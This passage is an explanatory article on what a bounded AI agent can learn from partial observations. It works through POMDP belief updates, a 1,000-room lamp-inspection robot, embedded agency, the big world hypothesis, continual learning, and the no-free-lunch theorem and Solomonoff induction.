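# Bounded observation: what a general agent can and cannot learn from its sensors and simulations

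## What is the argument from bounded observation?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. A warehouse robot and a person are both agents. Both sense only a little of what surrounds them, follow one path through the world, and remember only some of what they encounter. According to the argument from bounded observation, an agent can therefore learn only about the small part of the world that it has observed. If this is right, it limits every general agent (one that has to cope with many tasks in many surroundings), however well the agent reasons.

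The conclusion can be read in a mild or a severe way, and the severe reading depends on a premise that the argument omits. Identifying that premise requires a few defined terms and a little probability theory.

### Acting when the state is hidden

The state of an environment is a description of it at one moment, complete enough to fix the probabilities of what follows each action. An observation is what the agent's sensors deliver at one moment, and it usually contains much less information than the state. The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on its history and, if it has one, its goal. A world model is a predictor of what the environment will do after each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation that captures aspects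 of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. The narrower sense suits the argument better because a predictor can be right or wrong about places the agent has never been.

Partial observability is the condition in which an observation does not determine the state. Its standard mathematical description is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which has these parts:

- a set S of states
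- a set A of actions
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′): the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′
- a set Ω of possible observations
- observation probabilities O(s′, a, o): the chance that the agent receives observation o when action a has brought it to state s′

Most versions add a reward function, which defines success by scoring each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The environment always runs on the full state, so partial observability limits only the agent, as Jiang (2023) points out in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*.

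Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought this model from operations research into artificial intelligence. Their example is a robot in an office building. Its wheels sometimes overshoot, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to its sensors. If the robot responded only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same, so it needs a memory. It should keep a belief state, which is the probability distribution over possible states given its history. If the belief state is computed correctly, the robot could learn nothing more about the present state from further details of its past.

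The robot updates its belief state b after each action a and observation o. It first predicts, spreading its old probabilities over the states to which the action may have led. It then weights each of those states by the chance that the state would have produced the observation it actually received, and rescales so that the total is one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

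Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with four squares in a row and the goal on square 3. The goal looks different from the other three squares, which look identical to each other. The action EAST moves the agent one square to the right with probability 0.9 and one to the left with probability 0.1. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. At the start, the agent assigns equal probability to being on each of the three non-goal squares.

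| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after EAST | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Belief after seeing an ordinary square | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Belief after a second EAST, ordinary square again | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

After the first move, a third of the probability is on the goal. The agent does not see the goal, so that third drops out, and dividing what remains by 0.667 gives the third row. The agent saw the same blank square at every step, but it still went from complete uncertainty among three places to nearly three-to-one odds on one of them because it could reason with T and O. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete and correct model of how its world works, including the map, and needs only to find out where it is. An agent that must also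 learn T and O from experience faces a harder problem.

### A building with 1,000 rooms

An example is an inspection robot with one camera in a building of 1,000 rooms, each with a number and a lamp that is on or off. The robot's pass opens 400 of the doors. At each step it enters a room, and the camera shows the room's number and whether its lamp is on. A state of this world consists of the robot's position and the setting of every lamp, so there are 1,000 × 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰⁴.

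Three separate bounds keep the robot from learning that state. One is in its sensors. A single image shows only the robot's position and whether one lamp is on, so 2⁹⁹⁹ different states would produce the same image. A sharper camera would not help, because the other lamps are behind walls.

The robot's path also limits what it can observe. In a million steps it passes through at most about a million of the 10³⁰⁴ states, and it has no route into the 600 locked rooms. Much of the older theory of learning from interaction loosens this limit by assuming that an agent keeps returning to the same states or that its environment restarts from time to time. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) drops the restarts and treats experience as one endless stream of actions and observations. In its example, an agent at a computer terminal connected to the World Wide Web can need an intractably long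 or infinite time to learn everything relevant.

The remaining bound is memory. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) defines a bounded agent as one with a finite set of internal states, which it updates using only its current internal state and the latest action and observation. An internal state covers everything about the agent, including its parameters and update rules, and is separate from the state of the environment. The agent loses whatever an update discards, unless it observes it again. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) writes the limit as a cap on information, I(Hₜ; Uₜ) ≤ c, where the internal state U at time t may carry at most c units of information about the history H up to then. The two formulations are closely related, because an agent with N internal states can carry at most log₂ N bits about its past, or two bits for four states. If the lamps are independent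 of one another, the robot needs 400 bits just to retain its last reading from each room it can enter, and with 100 bits it has to discard most of those readings.

An exact belief state is far beyond any such budget, because a probability distribution over all possible lamp patterns takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 numbers in general. If the lamps are independent, it takes only 1,000, one for each lamp, so the memory a robot needs depends heavily on how the parts of its world are related.

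Distinguishing these bounds is useful because they have different remedies. A master key would open the 600 locked rooms, but the robot would still see only one lamp at a time. Live feeds from every room would remove the blind spots, but a robot with 100 bits of memory could not retain what they showed.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument's philosophical source is a contrast between two characters in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). Alexei plays a video game. He observes it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, she can change herself, and there is no clear boundary between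 her inputs and outputs and everything else. She is also necessarily smaller than the whole environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, which would have to include a full model of herself.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it has more computing power than any environment it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the dualism in terms of the agent's policy, which events in the environment cannot overwrite. The obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions together with its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, mostly without proof, that this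 fails, but the 2025 paper reports some positive results as well as negative ones.

*Embedded World-Models*, from Demski and Garrabrant's institution, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes what is lost in the move from Alexei to Emmy. In its account, an agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it and think through the consequences of every possible course of action. If the agent is unsure which environment it is in, it can hold all the candidates at once and rule them out as evidence comes in. An agent inside its environment cannot do any of this in a straightforward way.

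A recent theorem ties the contrast to the bounds on the robot. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model the environment as a computation that follows the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a finite patch of the grid that follows the same rule as the rest. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that when the outside influences the patch only through its inputs, the patch is equivalent to an agent acting in a POMDP, limited by the size of its internal state space. Partial observability and finite memory therefore follow from the agent being part of its world and don't have to be assumed separately. The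 work is motivated by the big world hypothesis, which holds that in many problems the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent.

Work on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, has led to much the same picture from the practical side. Precup, in a set of lecture slides titled *Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that sees a vast world through a "narrow aperture of experience". The agent must learn everything from one stream of observations, actions and rewards, and it has time for only one trajectory, which covers a minuscule fraction of those possible. To give a sense of scale, she takes a human life of 100 years at 640 muscle activations a second, which comes to about 2 trillion motor actions (the slide has 20 trillion, apparently a slip). That is tiny compared with the 10³⁰⁴ states of a building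 containing only lamps.

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the reasoning is short:

1. An agent observes only a tiny part of its environment.
2. An agent learns only from what it observes.
3. Therefore an agent learns only about that tiny part.

Any agent inside a large world observes only a tiny part of it, though how tiny depends on what one counts. The robot sees almost none of the states, but it can see 400 of the 1,000 lamps. People who want the building inspected care about lamps, so seeing a tiny share of states does not by itself show that the robot is badly informed.

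The claim that an agent learns only from what it observes is nearly true by definition, if "observes" includes everything that reaches the agent, such as maps and written reports. The claim doesn't cover knowledge that designers build in. Kaelbling and colleagues, for example, built the layout of the corridors into their robot.

The problem with the argument is its step from what an agent learns *from* to what it learns *about*. Evidence gathered in one place can be evidence of something elsewhere. Whether the step succeeds depends on how strong the conclusion is.

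On the weak reading, the agent's knowledge is uneven and incomplete. The robot knows more about the rooms it has entered than about the locked ones, and it stays uncertain about some lamps no matter how long it patrols. On the strong reading, the agent knows nothing beyond what it saw, so the robot knows nothing about the 600 locked rooms.

The strong reading follows only if we add the premise that the seen part carries no information about the rest, or P(rest | seen) = P(rest). Some worlds satisfy this premise. Suppose a separate fair coin toss decides whether each lamp in a building is on, and the robot knows this. After the robot inspects all 400 rooms open to it, the lamp in any given locked room still has a 0.5 probability of being on, so the strong conclusion is correct for the lamps in that building.

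Suppose the robot instead starts by giving probability 0.5 to the separate coin tosses and 0.5 to a master switch that turns every lamp on or off together, with either setting equally likely. It enters three rooms and finds all three lamps on. This had a probability of 1/2 under the master switch and 1/8 under separate tosses, so the probability of the master switch rises to 0.8. The probability that a lamp in a locked room is on becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The robot has therefore learned something about 600 rooms it can never enter from the three it entered. If one of the three lamps had been off, the robot would have ruled out the master switch, and the probability for a locked room would have returned to 0.5.

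The inference needed a world in which the lamps may be linked and an agent whose starting beliefs allow for that. A robot that assigned zero probability to a master switch would have seen the same three lamps and learned nothing about the locked rooms. Precup makes the point about the world in her slides: if every possible course of experience were completely different from every other, there would be nothing interesting to learn.

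Some published statements come close to the strong conclusion. Jiang writes that one cannot expect a model trained on a fixed dataset to learn tasks outside the scope of that dataset. This is reasonable as a warning about the range of tasks, but a claim that nothing carries over to unseen cases would be hard to reconcile with the rest of his thesis, where agents trained by trial and error on automatically generated race tracks went on to drive reconstructions of Formula 1 circuits that were not in their training.

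The weak conclusion also has a hidden but much milder premise, that what the agent sees does not determine everything else. A robot that was certain of the master switch would need to see only one lamp to know the state of all thousand. It would also need little memory, since the rule "all lamps agree" takes up no more space for a million lamps than for ten. MIRI similarly concedes, in discussing Emmy, that an agent smaller than its world might still contain the right model of it, including the true physics and initial conditions, but be able to work out the consequences only very approximately.

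## How much larger than the agent is its world, and does a larger agent close the gap?

If the inspection robot checks one room a minute without a break, it makes 525,600 checks a year. A robot that had started at the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10¹⁶ checks by now, while the building's lamps have about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations. By this count, the argument's first premise, that an agent observes only a tiny part of its environment, is clearly true, and a better robot could not change that.

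The world seems much smaller when we count lamps instead of states. A round of the 400 open rooms takes six hours and forty minutes, so the robot reads every lamp it can reach 1,314 times a year. The number of states is so large because each additional lamp doubles it, but the robot needs only one more bit of memory to record that lamp. The lamps make up a 1,000-bit world, which is ten times the capacity of a robot with 100 bits of memory, and an owner could close that gap by buying more memory.

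A large number of states also doesn't necessarily make a task hard. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, yet a program can beat the best human players after seeing a negligible share of them in training. A measure of how much an agent is missing therefore has to depend on what the agent is likely to encounter.

### The chance of meeting something new

Alan Turing devised such a measure during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose the robot also photographs objects that people have left in the rooms and sorts them into kinds. After 1,000 photographs, 120 kinds have turned up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is then a 12% chance (120 ÷ 1,000) that the next photograph will show a kind the robot has never seen.

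The estimate uses each photograph to test how well the others covered what there was to see. If we set one photograph aside, its kind is missing from the other 999 only if that kind turned up once, which is true of 120 of the 1,000 photographs. The robot doesn't need to know how many kinds exist, and with 1,000 photographs the estimate is typically within a few percentage points of the truth.

The method assumes that the next observation is a random draw from the same source as the earlier ones, so photographs from the open rooms give no estimate for the locked ones. Video frames would not work either, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Hardly any kind would appear only once, and the estimate would be far too low. The result also depends on how finely the robot sorts its photographs into kinds. The estimate is 100% if any difference between two photographs counts as a difference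 in kind, because every photograph is then new, and it soon falls to zero if the robot records only whether a lamp is on or off.

The chance of seeing something new falls more slowly with experience when there are many rare kinds of things. If the robot picks one of the 400 open rooms at random each time, the chance that its next room is new is about 8% after 1,000 visits and about one in 74 billion after 10,000. But if the world has a long tail of rare things, and the chance of seeing a new kind is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, the robot needs 100,000 photographs to get from 12% to 1.2%, and ten million to reach 0.12%.

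Whether something is new to an agent also depends on its memory. A robot that has discarded its record of an object will treat the next one of that kind as new. A small agent can therefore keep finding new things in a world where a larger agent would have run out of them, and several of the formal results below depend on this.

### How much a person takes in and uses

There are measured figures for one natural agent, the human. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, 2025), Zheng and Meister estimate that human senses gather about a billion bits of information a second, while human behaviour carries about 10. The first figure starts from the eye's cones, the light-sensitive cells used in daylight. Each cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has about 6 million of them, which gives 1.6 billion bits a second. Typing is a typical case for the second figure. A good typist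 types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English text is so predictable.

The ratio is about 100 million to one. At 10 bits a second, a century of uninterrupted behaviour adds up to about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Comparing the sensory and behavioural figures does not reliably measure how much a person can learn, because they count different things. The sensory figure adds up what each receptor could transmit, even though neighbouring cones receive nearly the same light and much of their output is redundant. The behavioural figure covers deliberate choices, such as which key to press, but leaves out the constant small muscle corrections that keep a person upright while walking. Behaviour is also a poor guide to how much a person remembers, since someone can look at a photograph, do nothing about it,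 and recognise it a week later.

Even if both figures are right, they compare an agent's input with its output and don't measure the size of the world. They do suggest that sensing more of the world would barely change what a person does, because nearly all the sensory input people already receive has no effect on their deliberate behaviour.

### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton (2024) hypothesise in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* that many environments are much larger than the agent. The hypothesis concerns what the agent can represent as well as what it can see. In an earlier talk, which Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) summarises, Javed said that an agent in a big world cannot represent the optimal policy or the optimal value function, which gives the long-run reward an agent could expect from each situation. Even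 unlimited data would therefore leave it with an approximation. This limit is more serious than a shortage of observations, because an agent like Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy cannot overcome it by observing more.

In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed argue that because a small agent can only roughly approximate its world, it should fit the approximation to the part it is currently in, at the expense of other parts. When the agent moves on or its surroundings change, it has to adjust the approximation. Researchers call this tracking, in contrast to convergence, where the agent settles on one solution and keeps it. Sutton and Javed have an interest in this conclusion because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

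Sutton thinks the world will remain larger than any agent even as computers get bigger, mainly because it contains many other agents. Each of them may be as complex as the agent itself, and all of them can use cheaper computing power. A trading program that doubles in size may face rivals that have doubled too. Better hardware also tends to bring better sensors, so an agent may have more data to process as its capacity to process it grows. The same problem arises when an agent models itself, because expanding its memory to do so also expands what it has to model.

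These reasons apply well to markets, negotiation and much of ordinary life among people, but they are weaker for the inspection robot, which has no rivals and no need to model itself in full. The hypothesis is about "many" problems, so it has to be checked for each kind.

The opposing view is that a large enough agent can find a simple, fixed solution and stop learning. For example, no agent could store the products of all pairs of whole numbers, because there are infinitely many, but a short procedure can compute any of them. An agent that has learned the procedure gains nothing by adjusting it to the numbers it is currently multiplying. In conventional reinforcement learning, as Lewandowski and colleagues describe it, the environment has a bounded size, and designers can in principle scale an agent up until it exceeds that size. If so, the world is larger than the agent only until the agent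 has been scaled up enough.

Both sides can therefore accept that the world is vast. They disagree mainly about whether a good policy for it can fit in an agent and keep working without further changes.

Advocates don't always measure size in the same way either. Vincent (2026), the call for papers for the *"RL in Big Worlds" Workshop @RLC2026*, which Javed and Sutton helped to organise, defines a big world as an environment more complex than the learning agent, and suggests producing one by letting the environment use more resources. That is easy to arrange in an experiment, but the extra complexity may not affect anything relevant to the agent's goals. A McGill University (2026) lecture defines intelligence as the computational part of an agent's ability to predict and control its sensations while interacting with a vastly more complex world, so mastering a world of the agent's own size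 would not count as intelligence.

### What a small agent can still achieve

A small agent can still succeed in a complex world. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021), by Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, gives a performance guarantee for an agent with limited memory in an arbitrarily complex environment. The agent sorts every possible history into a limited number of internal states. For each state, it estimates how good each action is, starting with high estimates so that it will try actions it knows little about. This is an optimistic form of Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns the value of actions by trying them.

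Under the guarantee, the time the agent needs to approach its eventual performance depends on the number of its internal states and on how long it takes to evaluate the best policy it can represent, but not on the complexity of the environment. The guarantee also limits the eventual loss per step to at most a constant multiple of the distortion, which measures how much the true value of an action can differ between histories that the agent has put in the same internal state.

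Suppose the robot must switch off any lamp it finds on, and its memory holds only the current room number and whether the lamp there is on. Any two histories that end in the same room with the lamp on require the same action, whatever happened earlier. Distortion is therefore close to zero, and would be even if the building had a million rooms. Now suppose the robot must return at night to the rooms where the lamp was on at noon. Histories that require different routes can leave the same contents in its memory, so it will keep losing performance however long it practises.

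*Beyond the Markov Property* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) summarises the theorem for students by saying that an agent's loss relative to the best unbounded agent depends on the agent's size and the environment's complexity. Through distortion, a more complex environment can raise the loss that remains, but it does not make learning take longer. A larger agent helps only if its additional internal states separate histories that call for different actions. The night-time robot would perform no better with ten times the memory if it used the extra memory to record the colour of the doors.

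The result doesn't settle whether an agent should track or converge. The agent keeps updating its estimates, but it sorts histories by a rule fixed from the start, and the guarantee holds for that rule. The case for continual learning starts from the possibility that an agent might do better if it could revise what it remembers.

### Worlds that keep rewarding a larger agent

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* sets two requirements for an artificial world in which continual learning would be properly tested. One is that additional capacity should keep paying off. The agent's task is to predict its next observation, and its error is the average gap between the probabilities it assigns and those it would assign if it remembered its whole history. (The gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) Let L(c) be the smallest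 error that any agent with capacity c can achieve. An environment is k-complex if

L(c) = Θ(1 ÷ cᵏ)

which means that, apart from constant factors, the error falls as a power of capacity. In a 1-complex world an agent needs ten times the capacity to cut its error to a tenth. Here is how the error falls in two such worlds and in one where it halves with every ten units of added capacity. The figures are illustrative, and each column starts from an error of 1.

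| Capacity | 1-complex world | 0.1-complex world | Exponential decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 | less than 10⁻³⁰ |

In the last column, an agent of modest size has learned practically everything, so adding capacity gains it practically nothing. In the other two, a larger agent can always learn more. The paper describes this as no diminishing returns, but that is true only of the proportional reduction in error. In the 1-complex world, the first tenfold increase in capacity removes 0.9 of error and the second only 0.09.

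Under this definition, enlarging an agent in a k-complex world can make its error as small as one likes, but no finite agent reaches zero error. Halving the error takes twice the capacity when k is 1 and 1,024 times the capacity when k is 0.1. For many purposes, enlarging the agent would therefore be practical in a 1-complex world but not in a 0.1-complex one.

A comparison with large language models inspired the definition. Their prediction errors on new text have fallen roughly as a power of the computation used. This is evidence that text behaves like a big world over the range researchers have measured, but it doesn't show that the same curve continues beyond that range or holds for environments in which an agent acts.

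Most existing tests of continual learning fail the requirement because researchers build them by imposing changes on a dataset collected for ordinary training. In Permuted MNIST, for example, an agent learns to recognise handwritten digits, then has to learn again with the pixels of every image shuffled in a new way. Other tests introduce the digits a few at a time, reassign the labels of pictures at random, or switch an agent from one video game to another. These changes are abrupt and unlike those outside the laboratory. The underlying images are also so limited that a large agent either handles the changes easily or has capacity it cannot use.

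These tests often penalise an agent for any loss of old skills, too. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* treats forgetting differently, dividing the agent's total error into two parts:

- forgetting: information about the future that was in the agent's previous internal state, but is in neither its new internal state nor its latest observation
- implasticity: information about the future that was in an observation, but that the agent failed to take in

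By this measure, an agent makes no error when it forgets something that has no bearing on the future, such as a robot's reading of a lamp in a wing that has been demolished.

### When it pays never to stop learning

The second requirement is that the best possible agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning. In Permuted MNIST, even an agent with a perfect memory has to keep learning, because each shuffle is new. The more interesting worlds are those where a smaller agent would always have more to learn, even though an agent that remembered everything would eventually have nothing left to learn.

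Suppose the 400 open rooms are divided into four wings of 100, and each lamp's setting is fixed permanently by one toss of a fair coin. The robot can store 100 lamp readings and has to report a lamp's setting when asked. If the questions are about lamps picked at random from all 400, it may as well memorise any 100. It will be right about those and right half the time about the rest, for an average score of 62.5%. Replacing old readings with new ones would not change that score. The robot keeps receiving new information that it doesn't hold, but the optimal policy still converges. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* acknowledges cases of this kind, in which all of an agent's history is equally informative about its future.

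Now suppose the robot spends a week in each wing and the questions are always about the wing it is in. A robot that memorised one wing and then stopped learning would still score 62.5% overall. One that re-read the lamps each time it entered a wing could answer every question correctly after visiting all the rooms there. Continual learning is now worthwhile because the questions are about the robot's current surroundings, even though the lamps and the memory are unchanged. Sutton describes this situation when he recommends an approximation tuned to where the agent is.

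A robot with room for 400 readings would learn all the lamps in its first round and have no reason to keep learning. So the building is a big world only for the smaller robot, and it fails the requirement that every finite agent must keep learning. To meet that requirement, a world needs an unlimited supply of things that are worth knowing at some times but not at others.

"Learning" has a broader meaning here than usual in debates about current AI systems. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton objects that a large language model does not learn while people use it, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) never change. The interviewer replies that such systems keep memories of their users and learn from the text in front of them. The formal definition is consistent with the interviewer's view. An agent has stopped learning only when its entire internal state has stopped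 changing, so a model with fixed weights is still learning when new text changes its internal state. The argument therefore shows that a small agent in a big world needs an up-to-date memory, but it does not show whether the agent also needs to revise its weights. That would depend on whether the memory can hold what changes.

The paper proposes Rule 110 as an example of a big world. It is a line of cells that are each on or off, and a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. An infinite line of such cells can carry out any computation. The agent sees only a stretch of the line, and influences from the hidden part move inwards by one cell at each step. In the experiments, the line was a ring of 32 cells. A neural network saw 16 of them and had to predict their values up to 16 steps ahead. By the eighth step, every visible cell can depend on hidden ones.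 For predictions further ahead, doubling the network's capacity roughly halved its error. Some networks also stopped learning after a while, which is called loss of plasticity. Pulling their weights back towards the starting values helped to prevent this.

This supports the proposal only on a very small scale. A ring of 32 cells has about 4 billion states, and the experimenters reset it every 100 steps to keep it from falling into a loop. They acknowledge that a large enough agent could compress its entire history. The experiment shows that more capacity helps over the sizes they tried, in a finite world.

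### When the agent is part of the world

Lewandowski and colleagues model an agent as a finite part of an unbounded environment, so the environment exceeds the agent at any size. The agent's limits then follow from being part of the environment, not from a constraint that its designers could have loosened. Without outside input, an agent with N internal states must return to an earlier state after at most N steps and then repeat itself, so some patterns of behaviour are too long for it to produce. A larger agent can produce longer patterns, but it still has a limit.

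Being embedded in its world also limits how finely an agent can observe it, in both space and time. An agent has a minimum size, so it cannot read or alter arbitrarily small parts of its world. It may also need several steps of the environment to complete one step of its own, so some events may be too fast for it to register. Both limits would apply even if no walls blocked its view.

This establishes that some gap remains for every finite agent. It doesn't establish that the gap matters, since an agent might live in a quiet corner of an infinite grid and need to know very little. Lewandowski and colleagues supply the missing need by proposing a goal that always demands more capacity, which they call interactivity. It uses algorithmic complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence:

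interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

Behaviour includes what the agent observes and what it does. The first term is high when the future is complex, and the second is low when the past makes the future predictable. An agent therefore scores high only when its behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. A robot that goes back and forth between two rooms scores low because its behaviour is simple. One that tosses a coin at every door also scores low, because its past doesn't help predict what it will do next.

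Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's maximum interactivity lies between a fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, up to constants. They prove the lower bound by describing an agent that uses some of its capacity to store its history and the rest to simulate a smaller agent, searching through possible futures for the one that scores best. More capacity therefore always allows more interactivity.

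They also claim that interactivity measures the capability for continually adaptive behaviour, though they call this claim speculative and philosophical. One reason to doubt it is that a music box with a long, irregular tune would score well without adapting to anything. After it has played the tune once, its next performance is complicated but entirely predictable from the last.

The version of interactivity used in practice is less open to this objection. It replaces algorithmic complexity, which is in general impossible to compute, with prediction error. The agent predicts its own future behaviour twice, once with a predictor frozen in its current state and once with a predictor that keeps learning. Interactivity is the frozen predictor's error minus the learning predictor's error. An agent scores well by steering towards experiences that it cannot yet predict but can learn to predict.

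An agent with this goal should never stop learning. If its predictor stops changing, the predictor's two versions are identical and the score is zero. If its policy stops changing, the predictor can learn to predict it, and the score declines. The proof shows that convergence is always a mistake for some goals. But this depends on the goal, and an agent whose goal is to multiply correctly could learn the procedure and stop.

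The agent in the experiments had no outside world. It observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and chose the next one. The predictor was linear, meaning it could only form weighted sums of its inputs. The policy was a network of up to four layers. One version was also linear, and the other was made nonlinear by ReLU units, a common component that sets negative values to zero. The nonlinear policy's score collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. The linear policy kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear predictor could follow this wave for a short time, while one that kept learning could follow it indefinitely. Widening the linear network raised the score slightly, and adding layers raised it a lot.

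A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so the extra layers did not give the deeper policy a richer set of behaviours. According to Lewandowski and colleagues, the added layers let the policy change more quickly, so in this experiment greater capacity meant faster adaptation rather than more stored knowledge.

The failure of the nonlinear network is harder to interpret. Training looked ten steps ahead through up to four layers, which is like training a network 40 layers deep, and Lewandowski and colleagues say that the resulting instability may explain part of the difference. The linear predictor may also have favoured a linear policy. Most large AI systems today use nonlinear networks, but testing whether they would gain from size in the same way takes a lot of computation, because the amount this method needs rises with the number of steps ahead and with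 the square of the number of layers.

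## When does seeing a part teach an agent about the rest?

How much the inspection robot can learn about rooms it never enters depends on how their lamps are connected to the ones it sees. If it knows that a master switch controls all the lamps, it can work out the state of every lamp by seeing one. But if each lamp was set by a separate coin toss, the robot would still have to guess the last one after seeing 999 of 1,000.

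Real connections often fall between these extremes. Suppose one timer controls every lamp and is as likely to be on as off, but faulty wiring gives each lamp a 10% chance of showing the opposite of the timer's setting. If the robot finds its first lamp on, the timer is on with probability 0.9, and a lamp in a locked room is on with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second lit lamp raises this to 0.890 and a third to 0.899. It can never exceed 0.9, because the lamp in the locked room always has a 10% chance of showing the wrong setting. Checking three open rooms can therefore tell the robot almost as much about a locked one as checking all 400.

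These calculations assume the robot knows how the lamps are wired. If it doesn't, what it can learn depends on how likely it considers each possible wiring before it looks.

### If every possible world is equally likely

In 1996, David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorem for learning from examples. It shows that if all possible worlds are weighted equally, every prediction method does equally well, on average, on cases outside its data.

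There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings of 1,000 lamps. Once the robot has inspected 999 rooms, two of those settings fit what it saw, and they differ only in the last lamp, so any prediction about that lamp is right in one and wrong in the other. After 400 rooms, 2⁶⁰⁰ settings remain, and each locked lamp is on in half of them. Across these settings, a robot that expects the locked lamps to match the majority it has seen averages 300 correct predictions out of 600, the same as a robot that always expects the opposite.

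Giving every setting equal weight is the same as assuming that a separate fair coin decides each lamp. The average in the theorem therefore already assumes P(rest | seen) = P(rest), which is the premise that the strong reading of the argument from bounded observation needs.

An agent that weighs all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings equally is practically certain, before it opens any doors, that the building contains no pattern worth finding. All the lamps agree in only two of those settings. More generally, fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ computer programs are shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one setting in 10³⁰ has enough of a pattern for such a program to reproduce it. If the agent then finds 999 lamps on, it still gives the last one a probability of 0.5 of being on.

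The theorem shows that no method of learning works well in every possible world. To learn about what it hasn't seen, an agent must favour some worlds over others from the start. The theorem doesn't establish whether the favoured worlds resemble the actual one. A sceptic can point out that all our evidence of an orderly world comes from the part we have observed, and no further data would answer this objection. But the same doubt applies to every prediction, including that the robot's camera will work tomorrow.

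### If simple worlds are more likely

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to favour some worlds without choosing them by hand. His ideal predictor receives a stream of bits and uses every computer program that assigns probabilities to the next bit. A program L bits long starts with weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit of length halves its starting weight. After each bit arrives, the predictor multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that bit. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

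Suppose the predictor has seen every lamp except the one in room 617, and all of them were on. A program for "all on except in room 617" has to name the room, which makes it about ten bits longer than a program for "all on". Comparing just these two programs, the predictor gives odds of about 1,000 to one that the unseen lamp is on, whereas the agent with equal weights gave even odds.

Solomonoff also proved a limit on the predictor's errors. Let μₜ be the true probability that the next bit is 1 at step t, given the stream so far, and let Mₜ be the probability the predictor assigns. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. Then

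Σₜ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 ÷ 2) × K ≈ 0.35 K

where E stands for the expected value and the sum runs over the whole stream, however long. The proof rests on the starting weights. The true program has weight at least 2⁻ᴷ, so the probability that the predictor gives to any stretch of the stream is never less than 2⁻ᴷ times the true one. That caps its total disadvantage against a predictor that knew the truth all along, and the cap on squared errors follows.

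If the shortest program for the world is 1,000 bits long, the squared errors total at most about 347. The predictor can then expect to be wrong by 0.1 or more at most about 34,700 times, however long it runs. For a robot that receives one bit a minute, that is about 24 days of poor predictions.

The bound only compares the predictor's probabilities with the true ones. In the building of coin tosses, a predictor that always gives 0.5 therefore does perfectly, even though it provides no information about the state of any unseen lamp. No computer can run the method exactly, because it involves every possible program. The program lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes them by at most the length of a translator between the two. That difference hardly matters over an endless stream, but it can matter a great deal after three observations.

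The bound covers only the stream the agent actually receives, which is its most important restriction for an agent with locked doors. Two buildings that match in the 400 open rooms and differ in the 600 locked ones give the robot the same stream. The predictor favours simple buildings, so it will still make predictions about the locked rooms, but the bound doesn't guarantee that they are right. Similarly, if the robot always turns left at a junction, the bound doesn't cover what it would have seen on the right. If it gets a key years later, its errors in the newly opened rooms will count towards the same total, but the bound doesn't limit how late those errors can occur.

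### Three frames of a falling apple

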